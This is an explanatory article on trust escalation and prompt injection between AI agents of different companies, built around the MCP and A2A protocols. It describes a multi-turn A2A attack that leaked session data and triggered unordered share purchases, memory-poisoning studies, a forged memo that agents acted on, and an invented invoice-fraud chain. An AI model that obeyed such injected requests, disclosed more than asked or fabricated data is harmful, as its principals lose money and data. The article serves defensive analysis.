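# Trust escalation and persuasion between AI agents of different organisations

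## Agents, organisations and what it means for one agent to trust another

An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it plan, use tools and act over several steps. Businesses first used agents for internal jobs such as writing code, sorting documents and answering staff questions. Some now let their agents deal with outsiders, who may use agents too. For example, a buyer's agent may ask a seller's agent for a quote, or the assistant on a phone may hand a job to an agent inside another company's app. Each agent then acts on messages from software that its owner did not build and cannot inspect.

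Trust escalation occurs when an agent comes to rely on another more than its owner would accept, going a little further with each exchange or each link in a chain of agents. An agent may also persuade, deceive or threaten another into an action that harms the other's owner or somebody outside the deal. Both problems are as old as trade between people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Australian government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says much the same about agent failures in general. None is entirely new, but agents make them faster and larger and leave people fewer chances to step in.

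An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and the agent's authority is what the principal has permitted it to do. The counterparty is the agent on the other side of an exchange, acting for a different principal.

### What an agent is made of, and how it can mistake data for orders

The fullest account of how agents from different companies interact is *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), from the Gradient Institute, a research body that the same Australian department commissioned. It divides an agent into three parts. The model does the planning. The harness is the program around the model that turns its text into actions and turns the results back into text. The scaffold adds tools, file access, web access and memory, which is usually a store of notes that the agent can consult later. Together, the three parts run a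 loop in which the agent plans a step, takes it, looks at the outcome and plans again. Reid and colleagues caution that words such as "plan" and "negotiate" describe what an agent puts out and don't imply human-like understanding.

An agent's weak point is the text that goes into its model. The harness assembles this text from the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, any files or web pages the agent has opened, the output of its tools, and messages from other agents. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than the contents of a web page, but this training makes the model only tend to do so, without guaranteeing it. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, whereas a programmer querying a database can send the command and the customer's data separately, so that the database never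 executes the data. Someone can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

Untrusted instructions are harder to handle when they come from other agents than when they come from web pages. An agent that summarises a page can, in principle, ignore every instruction on it, but an agent that buys from suppliers has to answer legitimate requests to confirm a quantity, choose between two delivery dates or supply a tax number. It has to act on some requests from strangers and refuse others, and both kinds reach the model as ordinary sentences.

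### The two protocols that carry the traffic

Developers have largely settled on two open standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for connecting an agent to its tools and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for connecting agents to each other. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant that urgently needs ingredients. The restaurant's agent reads the stock list through MCP, then uses A2A to ask several suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times. One of them may offer a substitute for an item that has run out. Two further standards handle the checkout and the proof that somebody authorised the payment.

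The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts both standards, describes three participants in MCP. The host is the application a person uses, and the client is a connector inside it. The server is a program that can offer the model tools (functions it may call, such as a search), resources (documents and records) and prompts (reusable templates). The maintainers released a substantially reworked specification on 28 July 2026. According to their release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), the new version drops sessions, so each request stands alone and carries the client's name, version and capabilities. In the maintainers' sample request, the name is a plain label that the client fills in itself. Proof of identity is handled separately, through authorisation, which the same release tightens, for instance by tying a client's credentials to the one authority that issued them. The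 maintainers count close to half a billion downloads a month across their main software kits, though download figures include many automatic reinstallations.

MCP servers can label their own tools, so a client has to decide whether to trust the labels. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example of a client that runs a tool without asking anyone when a trusted server has marked it read-only, but asks for confirmation when it is marked "destructive". Because the server writes the label itself, the label's value depends entirely on whether the client was right to trust the server.

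*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes four basic objects in A2A. An Agent Card is a file, normally at a fixed web address, that lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A task is a unit of work with its own ID and a state such as working, completed, or waiting for input. Messages pass between the two sides while the task runs, and artifacts are the task's outputs. An agent that routes work reads the skills on the card when it decides which agent to ask, so text written by one company influences another company's model before the two agents have exchanged any messages.

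Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM's rival protocol merged into it in August 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. In August 2026, the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, which already hosted MCP (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporting organisations in April, and the protocol's backers were still using that number in August. An organisation counted as a supporter can go years without letting any of its agents talk to another firm's.

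### Where agents of different organisations already meet

The clearest case with an agent on each side comes from mobile phones. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, its operating system's built-in assistant, with agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect. Users can ask Celia to send a message or start a call, with an authorisation step on both sides. The foundation promotes the protocol and publishes no figures on how often these exchanges happen or fail. The tasks it lists are modest, and the user is a customer of both companies.

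In commercial bargaining the two sides have conflicting interests, but agents still mostly negotiate with people. Reid and colleagues cite Walmart, which uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with suppliers' human staff within limits that Walmart sets. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates by phone and email for operators such as DHL, Ryder and Flexport, and they too deal largely with people at the carriers. A third setting is open-source software. Contributors to OpenClaw, a free framework for building personal agents, use coding agents to write much of its code. Those agents belong to different people and affect one another through the shared code, even when they don't exchange messages.

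It is unclear how common any of this is. The Agentic AI Foundation describes A2A as running in production in finance, supply chains and corporate IT. Reid and colleagues, who interviewed people at marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups in mid-2026, reported instead that companies own several agents but rarely connect them on purpose, and that agents dealing with outsiders work under tight restrictions. Both accounts can be true, since a few firms may use A2A in production while most have yet to try it. The interviews are the better guide to ordinary practice because the interviewees, though a small and selected group, had no standard to promote.

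A company can end up in agent-to-agent dealings without deciding to. It may build a customer-service agent for human customers, and a customer may then send an AI browser or a personal agent instead. Reid and colleagues warn that the company then has an outside agent in its system that it never tested for and may not notice, since nothing can force that agent to identify itself as an agent. Tests meant to tell people from machines increasingly fail against capable agents.

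### What an organisation loses at its boundary

The organisational boundary is the line beyond which an organisation cannot inspect, configure or stop the agents it deals with. Inside a company, an engineer who doubts an agent can read its instructions, its memory and the record of its steps. Across the boundary she can see very little, as the designers of A2A intended. Ghumare writes that a client receives a card, a task number and the states the task passes through, and never sees the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* presents this as a good fit with the ordinary security of web services, where a client does not see inside a server either. Keeping an agent's notes private also makes commercial sense, because a buyer whose agent exposed them would show the seller the highest price it was ready to pay.

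Agents in different organisations also lack shared logs. Each company's records and monitoring cover only its own systems, and the two sets stay separate unless somebody has arranged beforehand to combine them. In a dispute over who agreed to what, each company therefore starts with only a partial history.

A company also cannot shut down an agent that belongs to another company. It can cut the connection or, under A2A, ask the agent to cancel a task, but the agent runs on the other company's machines and decides how to carry out the work. A request to cancel a finished task produces an error.

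Finally, the principal loses the ability to reverse its agent's actions, which is often the most serious loss. Once an agent has committed its principal to a purchase or sent data to another organisation, the principal cannot undo this alone. It needs the other side's cooperation, a dispute clause or a court, and Reid and colleagues note that all of these work at the speed of people or legal processes.

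Reid and colleagues use "organisation" broadly, for any unit with its own governing authority, so two divisions of one business may count as separate organisations. But they treat a company and the vendor that runs its agent as joint deployers of a single agent, with no organisational boundary between them.

Their three tiers sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

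- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can inspect or stop any of them. Trust rests on provenance, the record of where something came from: the organisation knows each agent because it deployed each one.
- Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, which the participants negotiate or a platform imposes. A standing agreement between a buyer and a supplier is one example, and a marketplace is another. Trust rests on the agreement and on shared technical systems.
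- In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no common authority. The starting position is distrust. An organisation can confine its agent to a few narrow actions, or it can deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards.

The scheme's tiers do not depend on how capable the agents are or what they are working on. They are meant to show who can act when something goes wrong, which changes from tier to tier. In the scheme, an organisation enters a tier through its own deployment decisions. This fits badly with the paper's warning, since the firm whose customers start sending agents leaves singular governance without deciding anything.

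### An invented example

Suppose a manufacturer of water pumps buys bearings from an outside supplier. The manufacturer's purchasing agent reads stock levels through MCP and may place orders of up to €20,000 with approved suppliers. It deals over A2A with the supplier's sales agent, which has instructions to get good prices and clear old stock. The manufacturer's finance department runs a separate payment agent, which has access to the bank account and pays any invoice that the purchasing agent has matched to an order.

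The main boundary is between the purchasing agent and the sales agent. The sales agent cannot contact the payment agent directly, so it can reach the manufacturer's money only through what the purchasing agent accepts and passes on. If the two companies have a contract that covers their agents, the arrangement is federated. If the purchasing agent then finds a new supplier on the open web and starts talking to it, perhaps that same afternoon, it is in an open environment.

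### Trust, and the five questions inside it

One agent trusts another when it relies on the other's claims or requests without checking them. Reid and colleagues distinguish trust from trustworthiness, the property that would justify this reliance. An agent can trust an unreliable counterparty or waste effort checking a reliable one.

Trust varies in strength, in scope and in how easily the principal can revoke it. Strength is how much an agent will risk on another agent's unverified statement. The purchasing agent might accept a promised delivery date for €200 of spare bearings but ask for written confirmation if a production line depends on the delivery. Scope is the range of matters on which an agent relies on the other. The sales agent is a natural source for the supplier's own stock levels but a poor one for a rival's prices or for what the manufacturer's finance department has approved.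 Strength and scope can vary independently, and escalation can increase either.

How easily trust can be revoked depends on where it is stored. An administrator can cancel a login credential in one step, but a note in the purchasing agent's memory that this supplier's figures need no checking stays in force until somebody finds it. Revoking trust stops future reliance but doesn't undo orders already placed, which is why it matters so much that an organisation loses the ability to reverse actions once they cross its boundary. A principal who discovers misplaced trust late may still have to pay for all the orders that resulted from it.

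Whether an agent can trust a request depends on five questions: who is asking, whether the message is intact, whether the sender is allowed to make the request, whether the sender's claims are true, and what the sender intends. Each question requires different evidence, and answering one does not settle the others.

Identity and integrity need separate checks. When the purchasing agent downloads the supplier's Agent Card from a registry, an encrypted connection can prove that the registry is the real one, but somebody may have altered the card while it was stored there. According to the documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents, an altered card can send calls to a different host, remove a login requirement, or advertise abilities the real agent lacks. To protect the card, its publisher has to sign it with a key that the purchasing agent already trusts. The signature remains valid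 when intermediaries pass the card on unchanged.

A valid signature does not show that an agent is allowed to have what it asks for. Suppose the supplier's card is intact and the real sales agent asks for the manufacturer's sales forecast for next year. The sales agent still has no right to the forecast. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a post from a vendor of gateway software, makes the general point that a signed card neither authenticates the individual requests that follow nor shows that a caller has authorisation. The server has to decide whether to authorise the caller by its own policy. Even the protocol's promoters describe signed cards inconsistently. In August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation described them as a means of verifying identity, while Jones and Blount, on the foundation's own site three days later, described them as a check that nobody has changed the card. The second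 description is safer, because a signature identifies a company only if the client has some other reason to connect the key with that company.

An agent can have permission to make a request and still be wrong about the facts. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system, and one asked another to use a contact list that did not exist. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and become corrupted, and all of them began trying to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them there had never been a list. No outsider had broken in, and the agents were all permitted to ask one another for help.

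A claim can also be true as the sender means it but false as the reader understands it. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an order for coffee in a format that both companies accept. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates on 3 July. Neither has lied, and a check on the sender or the signature would find nothing wrong.

Finally, a true statement does not reveal an agent's intent, meaning the result its instructions and training steer it towards. The sales agent in the pump example might accurately report that an order of 5,000 bearings has a lower unit price than an order of 1,000, but leave out that the supplier is about to discontinue the model. The purchasing agent could verify the price and still buy stock that will soon be hard to match. Published prices raise the same problem without any conversation. The department describes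 two sellers' agents that each raise a price by a dollar and see that the other has matched the rise. Both prices are real, but a customer cannot tell from them whether the agents are following rising costs or have settled into a pattern that keeps prices high.

Intent is harder still to read because an agent's aim may differ from its principal's. Reid and colleagues describe a gap between what a principal meant by an instruction and how the agent interprets it while running, so even an honest statement from the supplier's managers would not fully establish what their sales agent intends. Signatures and permission systems do not establish it either. Without a shared agreement, intent can only be inferred from the counterparty's past behaviour, and Reid and colleagues consider such evidence easy to manipulate. For example, a sales agent that is steering towards one large, unchecked order gains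 by being scrupulous over the small orders before it.

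## How trust grows over repeated exchanges

Trust escalation requires repeated exchanges between two agents, and it ends when one of them takes a step that its principal would not approve even after reading the full record. In the pump example, the purchasing agent might first confirm a delivery address with the supplier's sales agent, later explain which production line needs the bearings, and finally send the manufacturer's sales forecast for next year.

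Trust escalation differs from what security engineers call privilege escalation, in which an intruder obtains permissions that the system's rules did not give him, for instance by turning an ordinary account into an administrator's. Somebody who reviews the list of accounts can find that change. Trust escalation can happen without any change in permissions. If the purchasing agent has always been able to send documents to approved suppliers, the forecast can leave the company once the agent becomes more willing to send what the sales agent asks for.

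A review of agent systems, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), similarly separates lasting memory from lasting authority. An agent with lasting memory keeps observations from earlier encounters, while one with lasting authority keeps credentials or permission to act after the original job has ended. The review treats lasting authority as a different kind of risk from lasting memory, and neither gives an agent a legitimate right to go on acting. Each can still make the other riskier. A note that a supplier is reliable does little harm if the agent must ask a person before each payment, but it can cost money the same day if the agent has standing access to the bank account.

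Most growth in trust is ordinary and useful. A buyer that checked its fortieth delivery as closely as its first would waste a lot of effort. More trust is warranted when past exchanges suggest that the new request is less likely to end badly, and when the principal would accept the possible loss. Forty punctual deliveries are good evidence that the next will be punctual, but poor evidence that the supplier will keep a forecast confidential, because no delivery tested that.

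A series of small orders filled without fault is weaker evidence than it seems about how a supplier will handle a much larger one. A clean record is evidence of reliability only to the extent that an unreliable supplier would be less likely to produce it. A supplier that botches one order in ten has about a 1.5% chance of filling forty without a fault, so a clean record is good evidence against that kind of carelessness. But suppose the manufacturer believes that one new supplier in ten plans to take a large order and disappear, and that every such supplier fills small orders perfectly. After forty clean deliveries, the chance that this supplier plans to disappear is still at least one in ten. It is higher if some of the other suppliers are careless, because they are less likely to have produced a clean record.

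### Long sessions and a moving point of comparison

Within one session, the input to an agent's model includes the conversation so far, including the agent's own answers, so a request that would look odd at the start can look like a small step from the previous one. A check that compares each request only with the one before it has the same weakness. If it allows each request to be a little more sensitive than the last, ten requests can take the agent far from its task without failing the check.

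In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack of this kind on two agents connected through A2A. One was a financial assistant that could read a user's portfolio and buy shares. The other was a research assistant that supplied market news, which the team had made malicious. The team built the test with Google's Agent Development Kit, according to DCOD, a French-language security blog. The user asked the financial assistant for the portfolio and then for a briefing on the AI market, and it passed the second request to the research assistant.

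In one demonstration, the research assistant asked the financial assistant a series of harmless-looking questions before delivering the news. Over the 17 entries in its log between the original query and the final result, the financial assistant revealed details of its configuration, the tools it could call and the entire session history. In the other demonstration, the research assistant added its own requirements to the task, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had never ordered. This version assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, which the questions in the first demonstration could have revealed. Both times, the news summary arrived as normal, and an ordinary chat window would have shown the user only that summary.

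The financial assistant had permission to buy shares throughout, so the attack changed how it used its authority without expanding it. Palo Alto Networks found no flaw in A2A itself and had not seen the attack outside its own tests. The company thinks any protocol that carries a conversation over several turns is exposed in the same way, and that MCP is less exposed because its servers mostly handle isolated calls. That difference is only limited reassurance, because the application that runs the model can keep the conversation and feed it back in at every step even if the protocol has no sessions.

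Palo Alto Networks, which sells products against such attacks, reports two successful attacks but no success rate. It also did not test what happens when the research assistant asks for everything at once. The demonstrations therefore show that the attack can be carried out within a session, but not whether it has to be gradual. The company's proposed check does follow from how the attack works. The client compares each instruction with the user's original request, rather than with the last message, and ends the session if the two no longer match.

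### Does friendly conversation change what a model accepts?

A controlled comparison exists for arguments, but not for requests for data. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) kept an argument fixed and varied what came before it. They paired two copies of the same model, one as a subject whose trust they measured and the other as a partner that tried to win that trust. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and collected the answers in July 2025.

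The researchers built trust in three ways. In the first, the subject and its partner made small talk for three turns each. In the second, the researchers inserted a friendly conversation of the same length that they had written. In the third, they told the subject in its standing instructions that it had a relationship with the partner, such as a long collaboration. They also combined the first and third methods.

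They then measured trust by the subject's own report, by the money it staked and by how easily it changed its answers. For the report, they adapted an 18-question scale that psychologists use for people in close relationships. For the stakes, they used 36 versions of an investment game, with budgets of $10, $1,000 or $100,000. The subject decides how much of its budget to hand to its partner, which receives a multiple of that sum and may return some of it.

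The researchers measured persuasion by having the partner send one message arguing against the subject's usual answer to a question, then counting how often the answer changed. The questions were 434 contested yes-or-no items, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere, and 1,225 comparisons between pairs of politicians. The message was always identical for a given question and model, so any difference had to come from the earlier conversation or the standing instructions.

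On the yes-or-no questions, the message alone changed GPT-4o's answer 36.3% of the time, Gemini's 77.6% and DeepSeek's 59.9%. Trust-building raised these rates significantly, and instructions to be trusting combined with live small talk generally raised them most. Gemini's rate rose less than the others' on these questions, perhaps because it was already high. The small talk was unrelated to the questions, and its style hardly mattered. A partner given no guidance on how to be friendly did about as well as partners told to use empathy or humour. Telling the subject only that its partner was another AI had a clearly weaker effect.

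Trust-building did not affect the models' reported trust and their investments in the same way. After the small talk, GPT-4o and Gemini reported much more faith in the partner, while DeepSeek's questionnaire answers barely changed. No model rated its partner significantly more dependable. In the investment games, trust-building mostly affected Gemini, though DeepSeek invested significantly less after it when the budgets were large. Even without trust-building, Gemini invested an average of 58.3% of the smallest budget but 33.3% of the largest. Friendliness therefore does not lead every model to make larger commitments, and some models become more careful as the possible loss grows.

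Buyl and colleagues also ranked all their methods by effectiveness on each measure and compared the rankings. The rankings agreed closely for measures of the same kind, but the correlations between stated trust, investment and persuasion ranged from low to strongly negative. For example, small talk with trusting instructions ranked first for persuasion but last in the investment games. These are correlations between methods, so they do not imply that an individual agent that reports high trust is harder to persuade. But they do mean that a company cannot use its agent's stated trust in a counterparty to judge how easily that counterparty could persuade the agent.

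The experiment differs from commerce in that each conversation was short, both sides ran the same model, and a model had nothing to lose by changing its answer about the moon. Developers have also replaced all three models since. But the central comparison is clean. The same message had a different effect after a few lines of irrelevant chat, which is a problem for anyone who judges a counterparty's messages one at a time.

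### Disclosure at different levels of trust

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information an agent gives away. One agent, the custodian, held sensitive information, and another, the seeker, asked for help with a task. In the standard example, the seeker needs a project team's total payroll to plan a budget. The total is enough, so a custodian that adds names or individual salaries has disclosed too much.

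The researchers wrote 19 scenarios, set in a company, on a deep-sea expedition and in a Mars colony. They set the custodian's trust in the seeker at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and recorded 1,488 chains of interaction with no people involved. Their main measure, the over-exposure rate, is the share of chains in which the custodian's final output contains anything beyond the minimum the task needs. A second measure, authorisation drift, is the variance of that rate across the three trust levels, so it is zero if the trust level makes no difference to the rate. DeepSeek's rates were 0.12, 0.42 and 0.50, which give a mean of 0.347 and a drift of 0.0268.

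The researchers also tried two defences on DeepSeek and on Llama-3-8B, a small model run on their own machines. One splits a secret among several custodians, so the seeker needs a minimum number of pieces to reconstruct it. The other adds a guardian agent that checks the custodian's planned reply against a policy, then allows it, trims it, refuses it or asks for verification. The table gives the results in AgentScope, one of three software frameworks in the study.

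| Model and defence | Over-exposure, low trust | Default trust | High trust | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, none | 5% | 34% | 41% | 0.0243 |
| Qwen, none | 13% | 37% | 56% | 0.0310 |
| DeepSeek, none | 12% | 42% | 50% | 0.0268 |
| DeepSeek, split secret | 21% | 30% | 39% | 0.0055 |
| DeepSeek, guardian | 10% | 33% | 40% | 0.0165 |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 5% | 22% | 71% | 0.0783 |
| Llama-3-8B, split secret | 15% | 25% | 38% | 0.0091 |
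| Llama-3-8B, guardian | 9% | 24% | 36% | 0.0128 |

Without a defence, over-exposure rose with trust for all four models, most steeply for Llama. The framework also affected the rate. When the researchers ran DeepSeek in AutoGen instead of AgentScope, the custodian over-exposed in 38% of chains even at low trust, and in 56% at high trust. Requests that were urgent or outside the custodian's normal duties led to over-exposure in 41% of cases, about twice the rate for open impersonation.

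The rise in disclosure is weaker evidence than it appears, because Xu and colleagues assigned trust in the prompt rather than letting it develop through experience. In some scenarios, they told the custodian that it trusted the seeker very much or not at all. They also tied the trust setting to how strictly the custodian refuses and how much detail it adds, so part of the increase follows from how they defined trust. They also claim that trust improves task success, but the success rates they report for Llama (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are identical to the over-exposure rates. These figures therefore cannot show that a company would lose a separate benefit by lowering trust.

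Some of the disclosures may not be mistakes. In one scenario, a gold warehouse is on fire, the manager cannot move the gold alone, and an employee asks for the door code. In AgentScope, GPT and DeepSeek never over-exposed information in this scenario at low trust and always did at the two higher trust settings. A human manager might well give the code to someone she trusted. The samples are also small. The published results cover six pairings of model and framework, with an average of about four chains per scenario and trust level in each pairing.

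The differences between models and the effect of the defences are more informative than the slope. Splitting the secret cut DeepSeek's drift by 79.5%, but its over-exposure at high trust fell only from 50% to 39%. Much of the flattening came from a rise in over-exposure at low trust, from 12% to 21%. The researchers attribute that rise to the extra messages, which their strict measure counts as slight exposure. The guardian lowered DeepSeek's over-exposure rate at every trust level. Neither defence came close to stopping disclosure at high trust, where at least 36% of chains still contained something they should not have.

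### Memory that carries a claim into later tasks

The sequence of small steps ends with the session unless the agent writes something down. Agents often have to, because a model works only with the text in front of it. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* quotes an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 in the AI Village, an experiment in which several agents work side by side: "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it."

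An agent can save a claim to memory without recording who made it. The sales agent writes that the manufacturer no longer needs a second quote for this type of bearing, and the purchasing agent saves the summary "no second quote needed for these bearings." A month later, the purchasing agent reads this as the manufacturer's own policy, although it came from the sales agent, which gains when nobody compares prices. The claim can then affect a purchase even if the sales agent is no longer involved.

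*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) measured how often agents store a planted item and how often it later influences them. The researchers prepared 16 attack scenarios, delivered by email or calendar invitation, and ran each one five times. The agents started with clean memories of a five-day working week and had no active defence. On average, they stored the planted item in 98% of cases, and it influenced how they handled a later, innocent request in about 60%. Part of the gap arose because agents running on Gemini and Llama took less accurate notes on what they read, which made the planted item less likely to match the later request. More accurate note-taking could therefore make this attack work more often.

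A trial that Emergence AI published in September 2026 gives the clearest example of how much time can pass between the two steps. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes the company as a start-up that helps small businesses build applications with AI. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, gives the fullest account of the design. Emergence ran eight simulated towns with ten agents each. Seven towns each ran on a single model: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Mistral Medium 3.5. The eighth mixed several models. Barkley counts seven towns, perhaps leaving out the mixed one. Most towns ran for 16 days. The agents earned a digital currency, voted on rules, built tools and remembered past events.

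Between the fourth and seventh days, the researchers sent malicious content in three waves: first a link from an unknown sender, then a similar message that appeared to come from another resident, and finally instructions in the text of a message. Seven towns lasted long enough to face the attack. The Grok town had shut down on its fourth day after its agents ran out of energy. Agents in all seven towns recognised the danger and warned their neighbours, but some kept handling the content, and several saved it to long-term memory as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack ended, one agent tried to open the malicious address again. Techno-Science points out that a check straight after the attack could have suggested that the problem was solved.

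Something similar happened on the tenth day with a forged memo that appeared to come from the town's administrator and warned of a law that would shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. No town verified the memo before acting on it. Agents in the DeepSeek town eventually checked it and published a denial after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version continued to circulate. A correction does not reach every copy of a claim that agents have already stored or passed on.

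The 46-hour delay is a single case from a world that the company built to expose weaknesses. One company ran every agent, so no message crossed an organisational boundary, and the sender of the link had not earned anybody's trust beforehand. More narrowly, the trial shows that agents could recognise a threat and still store it. Testing whether an agent can spot a bad message therefore doesn't test what the agent will do with that message two days later.

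### Building a good record in order to betray it

Neither Buyl and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues gave their agents a history of completed business, so they could not test an old way of exploiting trust, which is to behave well until the stakes are high enough and then cheat. A small calculation with invented numbers shows when this is profitable.

Suppose a buyer's agent limits a new seller's first order to $100 and doubles the limit after each settled order, up to $6,400. The buyer always orders the full amount allowed. An honest seller earns a margin *m* of 5% on each order. A seller that cheats keeps the whole value of the order, delivers nothing and never deals with this buyer again. The discount factor *d* is 0.9, so a dollar due one order from now is worth 90 cents to the seller today. The discount can reflect impatience or a chance that the relationship will end anyway.

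Let *L* be the size of the current order and *g* the factor by which the limit grows. Cheating now yields *L*. Filling this order honestly and cheating on the next one yields *mL* + *dgL*, which is this order's margin plus the discounted value of a larger theft. Dividing by *L* gives the condition for waiting:

*m* + *dg* > 1

While the limit doubles, the left side is 0.05 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.85, so the seller should wait. At the cap, *g* is 1 and the left side is 0.95, so waiting no longer pays. The seller therefore fills six orders, worth $6,300 in total, and earns $315. It then takes the seventh order, worth $6,400, and disappears. Discounted to the time of the first order, this plan is worth about $3,608, compared with about $1,907 for permanent honesty and $100 for cheating on the first order.

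The seller gains more by waiting than by cheating now whenever the growth factor *g* exceeds (1 − *m*)/*d*, which is about 1.06 here. If the limit rose by only 10% per order, the seller would still gain more by waiting, and the buyer would see a longer run of good behaviour before the same loss. The size of that loss depends on the cap, so limits on exposure are an important control.

At a constant limit, permanent honesty is worth *mL*/(1 − *d*), the sum of all future margins. This matches or exceeds the gain from taking *L* only if *d* is at least 1 − *m*, or 0.95 in this example. At the cap, staying honest is worth $3,200 to the seller, while stealing immediately is worth $6,400. Agents could raise *d* by trading many times a day, because money from the next order would arrive sooner and lose less value. They could also lower *d* by making it easier for buyers to switch suppliers, because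 a seller could then count less on getting the next order.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, 1982) showed that a selfish player may imitate an honest one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. If the players are certain that they are both selfish and know which round is the last, they should cheat in that round, hence also in the round before, and so on back to the start. But a small chance that one player returns cooperation for cooperation can give a selfish player reason to cooperate for most of a long game and cheat only near the end.

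The seller in the illustration behaves similarly, with the cap in place of the last round. The buyer's agent follows a fixed rule and risks more after each settled order, whereas both players in the 1982 model reason about what the other will do. A buyer that reasoned about the seller's choice would expect the seller not to deliver at the cap and might set the cap lower. It could still gain from dealing with a seller it was unsure of, because the goods from the first six orders do arrive.

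The strongest objection to the calculation is that few businesses can steal an order and vanish. The bearing supplier has a registered name, a contract and other customers. If the manufacturer could recover the full value of a stolen order half the time, the expected gain from cheating at the cap would fall to $3,200, equal to the value of staying honest. Any further penalty, such as legal costs or the loss of another customer, would make honesty more profitable than cheating. The betrayal case therefore poorly describes ordinary trade with an established supplier under contract.

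It fits better where the seller can return under a new name. If a seller could restart at $100 after every theft and repeat the plan indefinitely, the plan's value would rise from about $3,608 to about $6,915. Other parties might also fake a reputation for the seller, so that it could skip the small orders. A supplier could also keep its name, its contract and its record of forty clean deliveries after the agent that earned the record had been replaced. Palo Alto Networks lists a similar risk for A2A, that a trusted agent can turn malicious after a change to its Agent Card or internal logic.

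## How trust passes along a chain of agents

An outside agent can gain trust without slowly building a good record if an agent that others already trust repeats its request. The next agent then treats the request as the trusted agent's own, although it knows no more about where the request came from. According to Palo Alto Networks, developers often design agents to trust the agents they work with by default, so a bad request may only have to get past the first agent in a chain.

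People rely on inherited trust all the time. An accounts clerk who receives a payment order from the purchasing department doesn't phone the supplier, because purchasing should have done that already. This works as long as purchasing made the checks the clerk is relying on. An agent that receives a task from another agent often can't tell whether the sender checked a claim or only repeated it.

### From a supplier's message to a payment

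In the pump example, suppose an attacker has taken control of the supplier's sales agent. The manufacturer owes €18,400 for a delivery of bearings, and the sales agent sends the invoice over A2A. It also falsely claims that the supplier has changed banks and that the manufacturer's finance department has already confirmed the new account.

The purchasing agent's harness marks this text as coming from outside, and its log records the supplier's name and the task number. The purchasing agent compares the invoice with the order and finds that the goods, quantity and price match. It has no bank details because finance keeps those, so it copies the new account into a task for the payment agent and marks the details as confirmed.

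The payment agent can verify that the purchasing agent sent the task. It pays because the invoice matches an order and the amount is under the €20,000 limit.

| Step | What the recipient reads | Sender it can identify | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales agent to purchasing agent | An invoice, a new account, and a claim that finance confirmed it | The supplier | Nothing yet |
| Purchasing agent to payment agent | A task to pay, with the account marked as confirmed | The purchasing agent | The fact that both the account and the "confirmation" came from the supplier's agent |
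| Payment agent to bank | An amount and an account number | The manufacturer | The fact that neither agent checked the account |

The manufacturer loses track of where the account number came from when the purchasing agent shortens "The supplier's agent claims that finance confirmed the account" to "account confirmed". Summaries usually drop such details. A signature on the internal task would not help, because the purchasing agent really did send it. An investigator could later reconstruct the chain from the purchasing agent's log, but the payment agent doesn't read that log before it pays.

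Both of the manufacturer's agents did their ordinary jobs. Infobae points out that attacks of this kind are hard to detect because each agent may be doing exactly what its designers intended.

Some of the loss is deliberate. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* explains that agents using A2A share only the context the recipient needs for its task. In its example, a customer-support agent looks up an account and hands the case to a billing agent that can issue refunds. Leaving out the rest of the conversation protects the customer's privacy, but the billing agent would need that conversation to judge whether the customer had talked the support agent into the refund. Sending the whole conversation is also risky, because any instruction hidden in it would reach the billing agent.

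The text on an Agent Card can also gain trust. *One Agent to Rule Them All*, a conference presentation on A2A, describes a weakness in systems that copy text from an outside agent's card into the instructions of the agent that assigns work. The model may then give this text the weight that developers meant for the operator's own words.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, on a machine that many customers shared. The operators let the compiler write to files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, but that directory also held the billing records. Users could name a file where the compiler would save debugging information. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

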